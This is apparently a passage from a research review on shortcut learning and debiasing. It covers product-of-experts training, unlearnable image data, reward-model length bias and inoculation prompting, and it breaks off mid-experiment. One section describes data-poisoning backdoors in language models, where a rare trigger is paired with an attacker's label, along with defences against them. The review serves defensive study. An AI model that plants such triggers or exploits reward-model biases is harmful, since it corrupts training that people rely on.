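Even after long training, a model may rely on a shortcut over a wanted feature that predicts the label perfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number equalled the label, and another, ten times as large, agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time. The rest were noise. On test data in which the larger number usually disagreed with the label, the model scored below 40 per cent, and it was still doing no better than chance after 50,000 passes through the training data. By then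 its training loss was around a billionth, so a poor fit to the training data does not explain the result.

This happens because, when a linear model can separate the data, gradient descent moves towards the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A large feature needs only a small weight to reach that score. The model fitted the noise in the tenth of the examples that the shortcut got wrong, in effect memorising them. In the worked example, the same principle gives weights in the ratio 1 to k, so longer training never changes the shares. The result also suggests that a few clean examples may help less than a trainer hopes if the model has enough capacity to memorise them.

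Applying this to language models takes some care because they predict each token separately, and fitting one token well doesn't directly reduce the error on the next. In the Spanish records, most of the pressure to speak Spanish by default probably comes from the first word or two of each answer, since after "NATALIA VENDIÓ" the text already shows which language to continue in. The added line therefore probably has most of its effect on those first words.

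*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) uses the term "gradient starvation" for something slightly different. It argues that common words and phrases dominate the gradient in fine-tuning, which keeps the model from learning from rarer, more informative tokens. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) makes a similar argument about grammar and meaning, on the grounds that the loss curves more steeply in the directions that affect syntax. In both accounts, easy material slows the learning of the rest by producing large gradients. A supplied cue works by making the gradient small, so neither paper is direct evidence that such a cue will slow other learning.

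### The precedent in statistics

Statisticians have long used a version of this on purpose. Suppose an outcome y depends on a variable of interest x and a nuisance variable v, so that y = ax + bv plus noise. A regression that leaves out v gives x a coefficient of about

a + b · Cov(x, v) / Var(x)

which includes part of the effect of v whenever the two are correlated. Including v as a covariate lets it take up its own share of the fit, and the coefficient on x returns to about a.

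Machine-learning researchers first encountered the effect as a problem. In *Reducing Weight Undertraining in Structured Discriminative Learning*, Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum (2006) retell a story from Dean Pomerleau, who trained a neural network to steer a vehicle along a dirt road. The network drove well in one direction but swerved erratically in the other. It had learned to steer mostly by a ditch, which was always on the right in training but was on the left in the other direction. The road's edges were visible but faint, and the network had learned little about them. Sutton and colleagues reproduced the effect in logistic regression with ten weak features and one strong one. The stronger the single feature, the worse the model did when they removed it at test time, even though the weak features together held the same information.

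Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, turned this fault into a method. One of their tasks was to tell from people's tweets whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles. If most of the New Yorkers in the training data are men, a classifier learns to treat words that men use as evidence of New York. Landeiro and Culotta added the user's gender as an extra input during training, in order to "deliberately undertrain" the words that go with it. At test time gender is unknown, so they compute the prediction for each possible value and average:

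p(y | x) = Σᵥ p(y | x, v) p(v)

Here x is the text, v the gender and p(v) its frequency in the training data.

They could also make the extra input larger, and its size plays the same role as k. Where the link between gender and city differed sharply between training and test data, accuracy stayed low while the size was below 0.1, then rose by 15 points and levelled off once the size reached about 10. At that setting, the adjusted classifier beat an ordinary one by about 20 points on the most mismatched data and lost at most about 2 points where there was no mismatch. When 90 per cent of the New Yorkers in the training data were men, the adjustment pushed the weights of gendered words close to zero but only slightly reduced those of words about the two cities.

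A harder test used speeches from the Canadian Parliament. The task was to identify the speaker's party, and the covariate was whether that party was in government. In the older of two parliaments, every Liberal was on the government side, so the covariate predicted the label perfectly. In the newer one, the Conservatives governed. When the training data included only five speakers from the newer parliament, discarding much of the older data to balance the groups beat every other method by 5 to 15 points. The covariate method overtook it once there were 58 such speakers. This is what one would expect if a covariate that fits the whole target slows the learning of useful words as well as misleading ones. In a follow-up on six datasets, *Robust Text Classification Under Confounding Shift* (2018), the same researchers stress that it is important to control only for variables that really are confounders.

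*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) applies the method to clinical notes from two institutions, adding the institution as an input of adjustable size. When nobody has recorded the confounder, a separate classifier can predict it first, as in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017).

A supplied cue is similar but differs in two ways. Gender varies from one user to the next, so its share of the fit can be estimated from the data. The line about Spanish never varies, so its effect can't be distinguished from a change in the model's baseline. The split between the two then depends only on their relative sizes and the training procedure, as in the worked example. Landeiro and Culotta also average over values their model saw in training, whereas a trainer who deletes the added line gives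 the model a kind of input that fine-tuning never included.

### Shortcuts planted in photographs

The largest body of evidence on deliberately planted shortcuts comes from attempts to stop companies from training on people's pictures. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) add imperceptible noise to each picture. They alternate between training a network for a few steps and adjusting the noise to lower the network's loss further. A network trained on the finished pictures has very little error left to learn from.

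The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A standard network trained on clean pictures classified 94.8 per cent of clean test pictures correctly. Accuracy on those test pictures fell to 19.9 per cent when each training picture had its own noise, and to 16.4 per cent when all the training pictures in a class shared the same noise. Guessing would give 10 per cent.

Random noise, with one pattern per class, also worked eventually, but anyone could defeat it by stopping training early, at around the fifteenth pass through the data. The optimised noise worked from the start. Random noise therefore has the same early delay as an arbitrary token, while optimised noise, like an instruction the model already follows, avoids it.

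To find out why such noise works, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, took the noise from several published methods and fitted a linear classifier to it without the pictures. The classifier's accuracy was at least 91.5 per cent for every method and 100 per cent for most. On the clean pictures, it was 49.9 per cent. Yu and colleagues then skipped the optimisation and generated random noise that a linear classifier could separate. This took under three seconds, against more than seven hours for the optimised noise on a larger set of photographs, and it cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.7 to 13.5 per cent. The noise had to come in small uniform blocks, because routine random cropping and flipping during training otherwise made it ineffective. A planted cue therefore also has to survive the variation that the training procedure introduces.

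The protection was selective by class. When Yu and colleagues marked three of the ten classes with noise, a network scored 0.6 per cent on those and 94.0 per cent on the others. But a trainer who supplies a cue usually needs the network to learn one trait from an example without learning another trait from the same example. These experiments did not test that, because the noise predicted the entire label. They show how thoroughly a cue can keep a network from learning useful features, but not whether the network can still learn some of them.

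The effect depended heavily on how many of the pictures carried noise. When Huang and colleagues added noise to 80 per cent of them, the network's accuracy recovered to about 87 per cent. Training on the clean 20 per cent alone gave 84.3 per cent, so the noisy pictures had contributed little. With the newer noise in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), the noisy pictures lowered accuracy. A network trained on a dataset with noise on half the pictures reached 69.7 per cent, compared with 91.2 per cent for training on the clean half alone.

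A model can also gain knowledge from other data. Huang and colleagues marked the photographs of 50 people in a collection of more than 10,000. The trained model correctly named those people only 16 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for everyone else. But it could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same person from the group of 50, because it had learned from the unmarked photographs how to compare faces.

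### What the networks learned anyway

Low accuracy on clean pictures shows that a network isn't using their content. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested whether such networks had learned useful features anyway. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, they took networks trained on marked pictures, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean pictures, a tenth of the original dataset. The baseline, a network with random weights, reached 36.0 per cent accuracy this way.

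The highest figure, 70.0 per cent, came from a method whose noise consists of features that networks use to recognise objects. This is weak evidence about absorption, because the network learned something useful from the noise itself. Random noise with one pattern per class is a better test, and there retraining the last layer raised accuracy from about 10 per cent to 66.8. The optimised noise of Huang and colleagues, also with one pattern per class, gave only 34.1 per cent, slightly below the baseline. Even then, the retrained network had a lower loss than the random one, which the researchers take as a sign that it had learned something.

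These are the best results from any point in training. With random noise, the useful features appeared in the first few passes and then deteriorated as training continued. This does not happen in the worked example, where the unwanted feature's contribution only grows. A real network can apparently overwrite features that no longer affect its loss. It is unclear whether a fine-tuned language model, which starts with far more to overwrite, would do the same.

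Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found an exception to the account given by Yu and colleagues. A linear classifier fitted one published type of noise only 39.6 per cent of the time, less often than it fitted clean pictures, yet the noise reduced a network's accuracy to 13.8 per cent. A small convolutional network can separate this noise easily. Evidently, a planted cue needs to be simple for the network that will learn it but need not be linearly separable.

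The marked pictures still contain everything the clean ones did. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the marked pictures, removed from each picture the directions the classifier relied on, and trained a new network on what was left. For optimised noise with one pattern per class, accuracy rose from 14.5 to 90.0 per cent.

Changing the training procedure alone can restore learning that a cue had blocked. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered to mislead it, brought accuracy back to 79 per cent. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) defeated all the leading methods of the time for making data unlearnable by slowing the learning in stages, from the layers nearest the input to the deeper ones. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) also reports that existing methods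 fail to keep data unlearnable. A cue that absorbs a trait under one training procedure may therefore absorb much less of it under another, even on identical data.

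## Training alongside a model that knows only the shortcut

Landeiro and Culotta gave the misleading variable its own input in the classifier. In 2019, researchers working on language understanding used a separate model for the shortcut. They first trained this bias-only model to predict the label from the shortcut alone, then froze it. Next, they trained a main model so that the two models' combined predictions were accurate. The combination is called a product of experts (PoE) because it multiplies the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results to sum to one. After training, they discarded the bias-only model and used the main model by itself. This is probably the closest earlier method to supplying a cue, since in both cases something outside the trained part accounts for the unwanted pattern and is then removed.

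Three 2019 papers proposed versions of this method: *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer), *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang), and *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson). All three tested it on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and often produced a contradiction by adding a "not". A model can therefore do well without seeing the premise. He, Zha and Wang got 61.8 per cent on SNLI with such a model, whereas always giving the most common label would score 34.2 per cent.

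### Multiplying the predictions

Let b be the probabilities that the frozen bias-only model gives to the labels, and p those of the main model. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, computed on

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

and only the main model's weights change.

Clark and colleagues justify the formula with Bayes' rule. Split the input x into the shortcut xᵇ and everything else, x⁻ᵇ, and let c be the label. Then

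p(c | x) ∝ p(c | x⁻ᵇ) · p(xᵇ | c, x⁻ᵇ)

Now assume that the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the label. Among contradictions, for example, the presence of "not" would have to reveal nothing about the rest of the sentence pair. The last factor then simplifies to p(xᵇ | c), which by Bayes' rule again equals p(c | xᵇ) p(xᵇ) / p(c). Since p(xᵇ) is the same for every label, this leaves

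p(c | x) ∝ p(c | x⁻ᵇ) · p(c | xᵇ) / p(c)

The bias-only model supplies p(c | xᵇ), and p(c) drops out if the labels are equally common. The main model has to supply p(c | x⁻ᵇ), the best prediction without the shortcut. It usually can't be trained to do this directly, because the shortcut can't be removed from the input. For example, deleting "not" from a sentence changes its meaning.

The derivation describes what the main model should learn but doesn't guarantee that it will. The main model still receives the whole input, including the shortcut, and Clark and colleagues expect the independence assumption to be too strong in many cases.

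### An undecided main model

Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives each a probability of 0.5. The gradient on the correct label's logit (its score before the softmax) has size 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the combined probability of that label.

| Bias-only model | Combined probability of the correct label | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| gives the correct label 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
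| gives the wrong label 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The main model learns almost nothing from examples the shortcut gets right, for the same reason as in gradient starvation. It learns almost twice as much as usual from examples the shortcut gets wrong, and these larger updates teach it to do something other than follow the shortcut. This happens only if some training examples contradict the shortcut.

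The two effects can balance exactly. Suppose a shortcut points to label A in 100 examples, and 98 of them really have label A. In ordinary training, each example pulls an undecided model with a force of 0.50, 98 towards A and two away from it, for a net pull of 48 towards A. With the bias-only model, the pull towards A is 98 × 0.02 = 1.96 and the pull away is 2 × 0.98 = 1.96, so these examples don't push the main model to start using the shortcut.

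This balance requires the bias-only model's confidence to match the shortcut's reliability exactly. If the bias-only model still gives A a probability of 0.98 but only 90 of the 100 examples have that label, the pulls are 1.8 towards A and 9.8 away. A main model with no other evidence settles where the combined probability of A is 0.90, which requires its own probability for A to be about 0.16. Deployed alone, it would treat the shortcut as evidence against the label that the shortcut usually indicates.

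If all 100 examples have label A, none of them trains the model against the shortcut. He et al. tested this by adding a prefix that named the correct label to some of the hypotheses. When 90 per cent of the training examples had a correct prefix, ordinary models lost about 20 points of accuracy on test data with random prefixes, while the debiased models lost at most about 5. When all the training examples had a correct prefix, every model did no better than guessing, because the ordinary models had learned only the prefix and the debiased ones had received no gradient.

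A bias-only model that predicts every label perfectly leaves the main model no gradient to learn from. He and colleagues call this the worst case. In language inference, it prevents the main model from learning the skill, because the same label has to teach both the shortcut and the skill. For a trainer who supplies a cue, however, it is close to the goal. Every answer in the Spanish records is in Spanish, so a perfect bias-only model for language would leave no gradient towards Spanish. The records also contain capitals, and if the bias-only model were indifferent between capitals and lower case, the main model would still be under pressure to learn them. Counterexamples are necessary to teach a model something in place of a shortcut, but absorption only requires that the model not learn the unwanted trait. An inoculation adapter works similarly, but acts inside the network instead of on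 the output probabilities.

### Variants

He and colleagues describe their method as fitting the residual, meaning whatever the bias-only model leaves unexplained. They add the two models' raw scores before the softmax, which is mathematically the same as multiplying the probabilities. Their version makes one feature of the loss easier to see. Up to a constant, it equals

−log p(y) + log Σₖ b(k) p(k)

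where y is the correct label and k runs over all the labels. The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalises the main model for putting its probability on the same labels as the bias-only model.

**Learned-Mixin.** Clark and colleagues built a dataset that breaks the independence assumption by adding one token to the start of each hypothesis and another to the end. In 80 per cent of the examples the start token matched the label nine times in ten, and in the rest it was random. The end token showed which kind of example it was. The bias-only model received only the start token, so it remained confident even when that token was random. The main model also received the end token and learned to cancel this misplaced confidence. On examples with a random start token, it assigned an average probability of 22.5 per cent to the label the token indicated, whereas a neutral model would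 assign 33 per cent. This is the overcorrection in the calculation above.

Their remedy lets the main model decide how much to trust the bias-only model on each example:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

The weight g(x) comes from the main model's last hidden layer and is always positive, so it can't reverse the shortcut's effect. On this dataset, g was almost exactly zero where the start token was random and about 1.9 elsewhere. The main model then gave the named label 34.5 per cent. Accuracy on test data with random tokens was 63.2 per cent with ordinary training, 71.9 with the plain product and 75.8 with the learned weight. Training on data without the shortcut gave 78.9.

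But the learned weight also opens a loophole. The main model can learn the shortcut itself and set g to zero, which is simply ordinary training. This happened on a reading-comprehension test, Adversarial SQuAD, in which each passage includes a distractor sentence that resembles the question. The average weight was 0.13 with one of the bias-only models, and the score was 42.3, compared with 42.5 for ordinary training. To close the loophole, Clark and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

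R = w · H(softmax(g(x) log b))

Here H is the entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal, and w sets the strength of the penalty. A weight near zero makes the bias-only part nearly uniform, so the penalty is large. With the penalty, the average weight rose to 5.16 and the score to 51.8, but the score on ordinary passages fell from 80.6 to 75.9.

The researchers acknowledge that they chose w using the test data, which is an important caveat to that gain. The values ranged from 0.005 to 2.0 across the tasks, so a trainer without such data would have little idea which value to try first. A prompt instruction has a similar weakness, because training can change how closely the model follows it, but a frozen bias-only model multiplied in at full strength avoids this problem.

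Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train the main model and the bias-only model together, which saves a training stage. They keep the bias-only model's loss from updating layers that the two models share, since the main model could otherwise learn the shortcut through those layers. They also handle several shortcuts by multiplying in the predictions of a separate bias-only model for each.

Their other method, debiased focal loss, weights examples instead of multiplying probabilities. It multiplies the main model's ordinary loss on each example by (1 − b(y))^γ, where b(y) is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label and γ is usually 2. Clark and colleagues use the same weighting with γ = 1 as a baseline. The weight reflects how well the shortcut predicts an example but not which label the shortcut favours. In one of Clark and colleagues' tests, an added token ruled out one of the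 three labels and left the other two equally likely. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50 per cent on nearly every example, so the weights were nearly all equal. Weighting raised accuracy only from 68.1 to 70.4 per cent, whereas multiplying probabilities raised it to 77.3.

The difference between reweighting examples and multiplying the two models' predictions matters even more when the shortcut is supplied on purpose. Giving a Spanish example less weight would weaken what the model learns about capitals as much as what it learns about Spanish, whereas multiplying the predictions can cancel one without affecting the other.

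The methods described so far require someone to know what the shortcut is. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, instead use a small language model as the bias-only model. It has about 4 million parameters, compared with the main model's 110 million, and trains on the same full inputs. They expect such a small model to learn mostly shortcuts, in line with simplicity bias. To check, they sorted 1,000 training examples that the small model had got wrong with high confidence. It had predicted a contradiction in 46 per cent of them, nearly always when the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 51 per cent, it had predicted that the premise implied the hypothesis, mostly when the two sentences shared many words. The small model had therefore learned both of the well-known shortcuts without the researchers specifying either.

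### Gains on hard tests, losses on ordinary ones

The usual test is HANS, a set of sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues wrote to expose the word-matching shortcut. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows accuracy on HANS and on ordinary MNLI data for BERT, a language model from 2018, trained on MNLI. The first four debiased rows come from Clark and colleagues, the next two from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, and the last two from Sanh and colleagues. The HANS figures in the last two rows are averages of the scores on the two halves.

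| Method | HANS, ordinary training | HANS, debiased | MNLI, ordinary training | MNLI, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | 62.4 | 67.9 | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Learned-Mixin | 62.4 | 64.0 | 84.2 | 84.3 |
| Learned-Mixin with entropy penalty | 62.4 | 66.2 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| Weighting the examples | 62.4 | 69.2 | 84.2 | 83.5 |
| Product, joint training | 61.9 | 66.3 | 84.5 | 84.2 |
| Debiased focal loss | 61.9 | 69.3 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
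| Product, weak learner | 62.4 | 68.8 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| Product, weak learner, plus ordinary loss | 62.4 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 83.3 |

The gains are modest, and plain weighting works as well as more elaborate methods. Scores on HANS also vary considerably between training runs, so small differences between the methods mean little. The averages also combine gains on some pairs with losses on others. With the weak learner alone, accuracy rose from 26.7 to 56.4 per cent on pairs where word matching gives the wrong answer, but fell from 98.1 to 81.1 per cent on pairs where it gives the right one.

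Some loss of accuracy on ordinary data is to be expected, because the shortcut helps there, but it isn't inevitable. On a fact-checking dataset where the claim alone often reveals the verdict, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised accuracy from 56.5 to 66.3 per cent on a balanced test and from 86.0 to 86.5 per cent on ordinary data. They also trained models on SNLI and tested them on twelve other sets of sentence pairs. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 3.8 points on the ten sets whose shortcuts differ from SNLI's, although they tuned the strength of the debiasing separately for each set.

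The choice of method can matter much more on other tasks. Clark and colleagues used a set of questions about images in which the typical answers change between training and test. For "What sport" questions, for example, the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The product raised accuracy only from 39.2 to 39.9 per cent, while Learned-Mixin reached 48.7, or 52.1 with the entropy penalty.

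The bias-only model also has to capture the right shortcut. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave it only the hypothesis, the main model scored 60.4 on HANS, slightly worse than with ordinary training. This is as expected, since detecting word overlap requires both sentences. However, He and colleagues got large gains on HANS with a hypothesis-only model, though features designed around word overlap worked better on two of the three kinds of sentence pair in HANS. Variation between runs may explain part of the disagreement.

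A recent replication, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026), adds little. It reports that accuracy on SNLI hardly changed, from 89.3 to 89.1 per cent, while agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85 to 45.0 per cent. Despite the title, the method weights examples and doesn't multiply probabilities. The weights depend on how confident the bias-only model is, whether or not it is right. By the stated formula, an example that the bias-only model gets wrong with 98 per cent confidence counts about a third as much as one on which its confidence is 50 per cent. The method therefore gives less weight to confidently misclassified examples, which a product of experts relies on.

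The figures are hard to interpret too. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7 per cent in one place and 45.8 in another. The higher figure can't come from the same test as the reported agreement of 45.0 per cent, because two models that are right 57.7 and 89.1 per cent of the time must both be right on at least 46.8 per cent of the examples. If 45.8 is correct, even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model 45.8 per cent of the time, so the fall to 45.0 would be an excellent result. The graph of the effect of debiasing strength comes from a simulation, and Mathew doesn't test on HANS.

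### When the bias-only model is too capable

When a bias-only model learns part of the real task, the main model learns less of that part. He He and colleagues tried a bias-only model that treats both sentences as unordered collections of words. It scored 81.2 per cent on SNLI, so it had clearly learned more than annotation quirks. With it in place, BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell from 90.8 to 84.7 per cent. An older model that ignores word order fell from 85.3 to 62.6 per cent, presumably because it could learn little that the bias-only model hadn't already learned.

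Sanh and colleagues got a more extreme result with a larger weak learner of 41.4 million parameters. The main model scored 97 per cent on the HANS pairs where word matching misleads, but only 3 per cent on the pairs where word matching works and 28 per cent on ordinary MNLI data, which is worse than guessing among three labels. Anyone who looked only at the misleading pairs would have picked this model as the best. A larger weak learner fits most of the training data confidently, so the main model gets most of its gradient from the weak learner's remaining mistakes. Here the main model apparently learned to give the opposite of the obvious answer.

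Sanh and colleagues reduce the damage by adding the ordinary loss, with a weight of 0.3, to the loss on the product. This lets the main model learn a little from every example. The added loss recovered about two points on MNLI but lost roughly half of the gain on the pairs where word matching misleads.

In *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared bias-only models of many sizes and found that the best size depends on the shortcut. For fact-checking from the claim alone, the best was a BERT as large as the main model. It raised accuracy on claims where this shortcut fails from 82.5 to 89.8 per cent without hurting ordinary accuracy. For fact-checking from the evidence alone, and for word overlap in language inference, the smallest BERT was best.

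A large bias-only model did no harm, probably because Zhao and colleagues trained each one only on examples that contain its shortcut, while Sanh and colleagues trained theirs on all the training data. What the bias-only model learns seems to matter more than how much it could learn. However, Zhao and colleagues also find that an overconfident bias-only model can hurt accuracy on ordinary data.

Supplied cues can have similar problems. The instruction "Answer in Spanish capitals" is like a bias-only model that has learned the task. Overconfidence corresponds to a cue that produces the unwanted trait more often than it appears in the training data. If a line about Spanish made the model answer in Spanish 98 per cent of the time but only 90 per cent of the training answers were Spanish, training could make the model less likely to use Spanish by default, or it could just make the model follow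 the line less strictly.

### What remains inside the model

These methods all evaluate the main model by its answers. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, examined its internal representations instead. They froze the trained models and fitted a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to each model's representations of sentence pairs. One probe was trained to detect whether every word of the hypothesis occurred in the premise. Others were trained to detect negation words, or a hypothesis that repeats a continuous stretch of the premise.

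A probe's accuracy alone is a poor measure of how easily the shortcut can be read from the representations, because a probe can memorise. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore used message length, as Marty and colleagues did for whole networks, and reported it as a compression score. This score is the number of bits needed to send the probe's labels without the representations, divided by the number needed with them. A higher score means the shortcut is easier to read.

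For word overlap on MNLI, the score was 1.4 for a network with random weights, 1.9 for pretrained BERT and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. Every debiasing method raised it further. A jointly trained product of experts with hand-made features reached 4.0, and focal loss with a small weak learner reached 4.9. With focal loss, raising γ to strengthen the debiasing also made the shortcut easier to read.

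Across seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, models that resisted the shortcut better usually also represented it more clearly. The correlation was positive in six cases, between 0.29 and 0.76, and negative (−0.26) for negation words on MNLI. Each correlation comes from only six to eight models, so none is precise. On SNLI, a few debiased models represented word overlap less clearly than the ordinary model did. Probes for nine other linguistic properties, such as tense, found little difference between debiased and ordinary models, so the pattern isn't simply due to better representations in general.

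This can happen because a product of experts constrains only the output, and a main model that has to correct for the shortcut must be able to detect it. A model can also recognise word overlap without treating it as a sign that one sentence implies the other. The result means that good behaviour on a test is weak evidence that training has removed anything.

Debiasing can also move a model from one shortcut to another, so blocking a shortcut encourages the model to learn the intended task only if no other easy shortcut is available. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested three debiasing strategies and found that they can make a model rely more on unidentified shortcuts. Even debiasing against every shallow feature in a dataset did not necessarily teach the model the intended task. This fits the experiments of Scimeca and colleagues, in which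 networks relied on size once colour was unavailable.

### Poisoned data and long answers

Some later work applies the idea to problems closer to fine-tuning. One is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds training examples that pair a rare trigger, such as an odd word, with a label of the attacker's choice. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats the trigger as a shortcut. It uses a shallow bias-only model to capture the trigger and trains the main model in a product of experts with that model. Attackers often change the labels of the examples they poison, and a product of experts gives extra weight to examples that the bias-only model gets wrong, some of which may be mislabeled. The method, denoised PoE, therefore also tries to limit the effect of wrong labels.

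*Setting the Trap* (Tang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) attaches a small "honeypot" module to the lower layers of a pretrained language model. These layers carry enough information to recognise a backdoor trigger but little about the task. The module therefore learns the trigger easily, and the main network learns less from the examples that the module already fits. As with a supplied cue, the defence relies on limiting what the main network learns from poisoned examples, so it needs no examples that contradict the shortcut.

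The method has also been applied to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. People often prefer longer answers, so reward models learn to favour length, and language models trained on their scores become wordy. In *Loose Lips Sink Ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) train a reward model in a product of experts with a second model that is meant to capture length. They disturb the second model's input so that it can't make much use of the content. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) in effect builds the supplied cue into the architecture, by putting two output heads on one shared network. It trains one head to correlate with length and the other not to, then discards the length head and trains the language model on the other head's scores.

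*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing length from the reward can cause other problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token of the answer. Raising the penalty from zero to its highest setting shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a trainer who checked only that would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty neither raised confidence nor lowered factual accuracy, which suggests that the penalty was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning in general. A likely reason is that a model can save words by leaving out its doubts, and reward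 models tend to score confident answers highly.

The experiment used a fixed penalty, so it doesn't show that a product of experts or a second head would have the same side effect. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the risk is general, however, because features such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated with one another. They describe the standard correction as

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − g · φ(x, y)

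where R is the learned reward for answer y to prompt x, φ measures the unwanted feature, and g is the reward's estimated reliance on it. This is the regression adjustment for a nuisance variable again, applied to a finished reward model. The estimate of g comes from a fixed set of answers, but training then moves the language model towards different answers, on which the reward may depend on length, or on other features, in a different way.

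They prove that no score computed on the fixed set alone can show whether a correction has worked. Their proof constructs four cases that differ only in the language model at the start of training and have identical scores on that set, even if the scores include the true quality of every answer. The correction succeeds in one case, and in another it improves the answers but shifts some pressure onto a different unwanted feature. In the remaining two it does harm, either through such a shift or by overcorrecting.

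Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to rule out a shift of this kind. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two different language models, or to select among their answers, and then measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as quality. The equivalent in the Spanish example would be to check the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers for changes other than Spanish, such as a drift into Portuguese.

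## Giving the cue as an instruction in the prompt

A product of experts needs a second model to account for the unwanted part of the data. Inoculation prompting instead uses the model being trained, by adding a prompt instruction to show the unwanted trait. Two groups, one led by Tan and the other by Wichers, developed the method separately in 2025 and agreed to announce it together under a shared name.

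As with the Spanish records, the trainer adds the instruction to the training prompts, leaves the answers unchanged and removes the instruction after fine-tuning. The method needs no extra data, no new loss function and no access to the model's internals, so it works even through a company's fine-tuning service. Tan and colleagues ran most of their experiments this way, on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

They put the instruction in the system prompt. Wichers and colleagues put it in the user's message, because in early tests putting it in the system prompt reduced the wanted ability more. Their main baseline is Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST), an earlier method that leaves the training prompts unchanged and adds a safety instruction at test time, such as a request for a general solution. PTST is a fair comparison because it takes just as little extra work.

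### Capitals without the Spanish

After fine-tuning with the line "You always speak in Spanish.", GPT-4.1 almost never answered the general chat questions in Spanish, but it often wrote in capitals. When the line was about capitals instead, the model never wrote in capitals but still answered in Spanish. However, the line about Spanish also made the model capitalise less, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why.

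They report that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did not have this problem, but their figures depend heavily on the test prompt. After training with the line about Spanish, the model gave 75 per cent of its answers in capitalised English when the system prompt asked it to be concise, but only 35 per cent under the default prompt. Another 4 per cent under the default prompt were in uncapitalised Spanish, so the remaining 61 per cent must have had both Spanish and capitals, or neither. After training with the line about capitals, nearly every answer under the default prompt was in uncapitalised Spanish.

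The researchers tracked how the habits formed by asking this model ten questions with one-word answers, such as the common word for H2O. They measured the probabilities of all-caps English answers ("WATER") and Spanish answers with ordinary capitalisation ("Agua"). When the training prompts included the line about Spanish, the all-caps English answers soon became very likely, although no training answer was in English. The probability of the Spanish answers with ordinary capitalisation levelled off early.

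The dataset that is half Spanish and half French gave an even cleaner separation. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model responded in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. When Tan and colleagues added the line about Spanish to the Spanish half only, the model responded in French and never in Spanish. Swapping the languages reversed the result. But this is weaker evidence of absorption, because the line now appears in only some records and shows which language follows. The French records have no system prompt, and neither do the test prompts, so a model that simply learned which language to use with and without the line would give the same result.

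### A planted correlation in restaurant reviews

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on a typical shortcut problem using CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with sentiment scores from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained a review and tags for the topics it mentions, such as food, service or ambiance. The researchers kept reviews that mention ambiance only if their score was 3 or 4, and other reviews only if their score was 0 to 2. This planted a correlation between ambiance and high scores, which the tags made easy to find. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to reply with the score alone.

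In the test data the correlation was reversed, so a model that had learned to reward ambiance would do badly. The researchers computed accuracy separately for each score and averaged the results, so that common scores wouldn't dominate. They repeated the training at least ten times with different random seeds. For comparison, they trained a model on reviews without the correlation.

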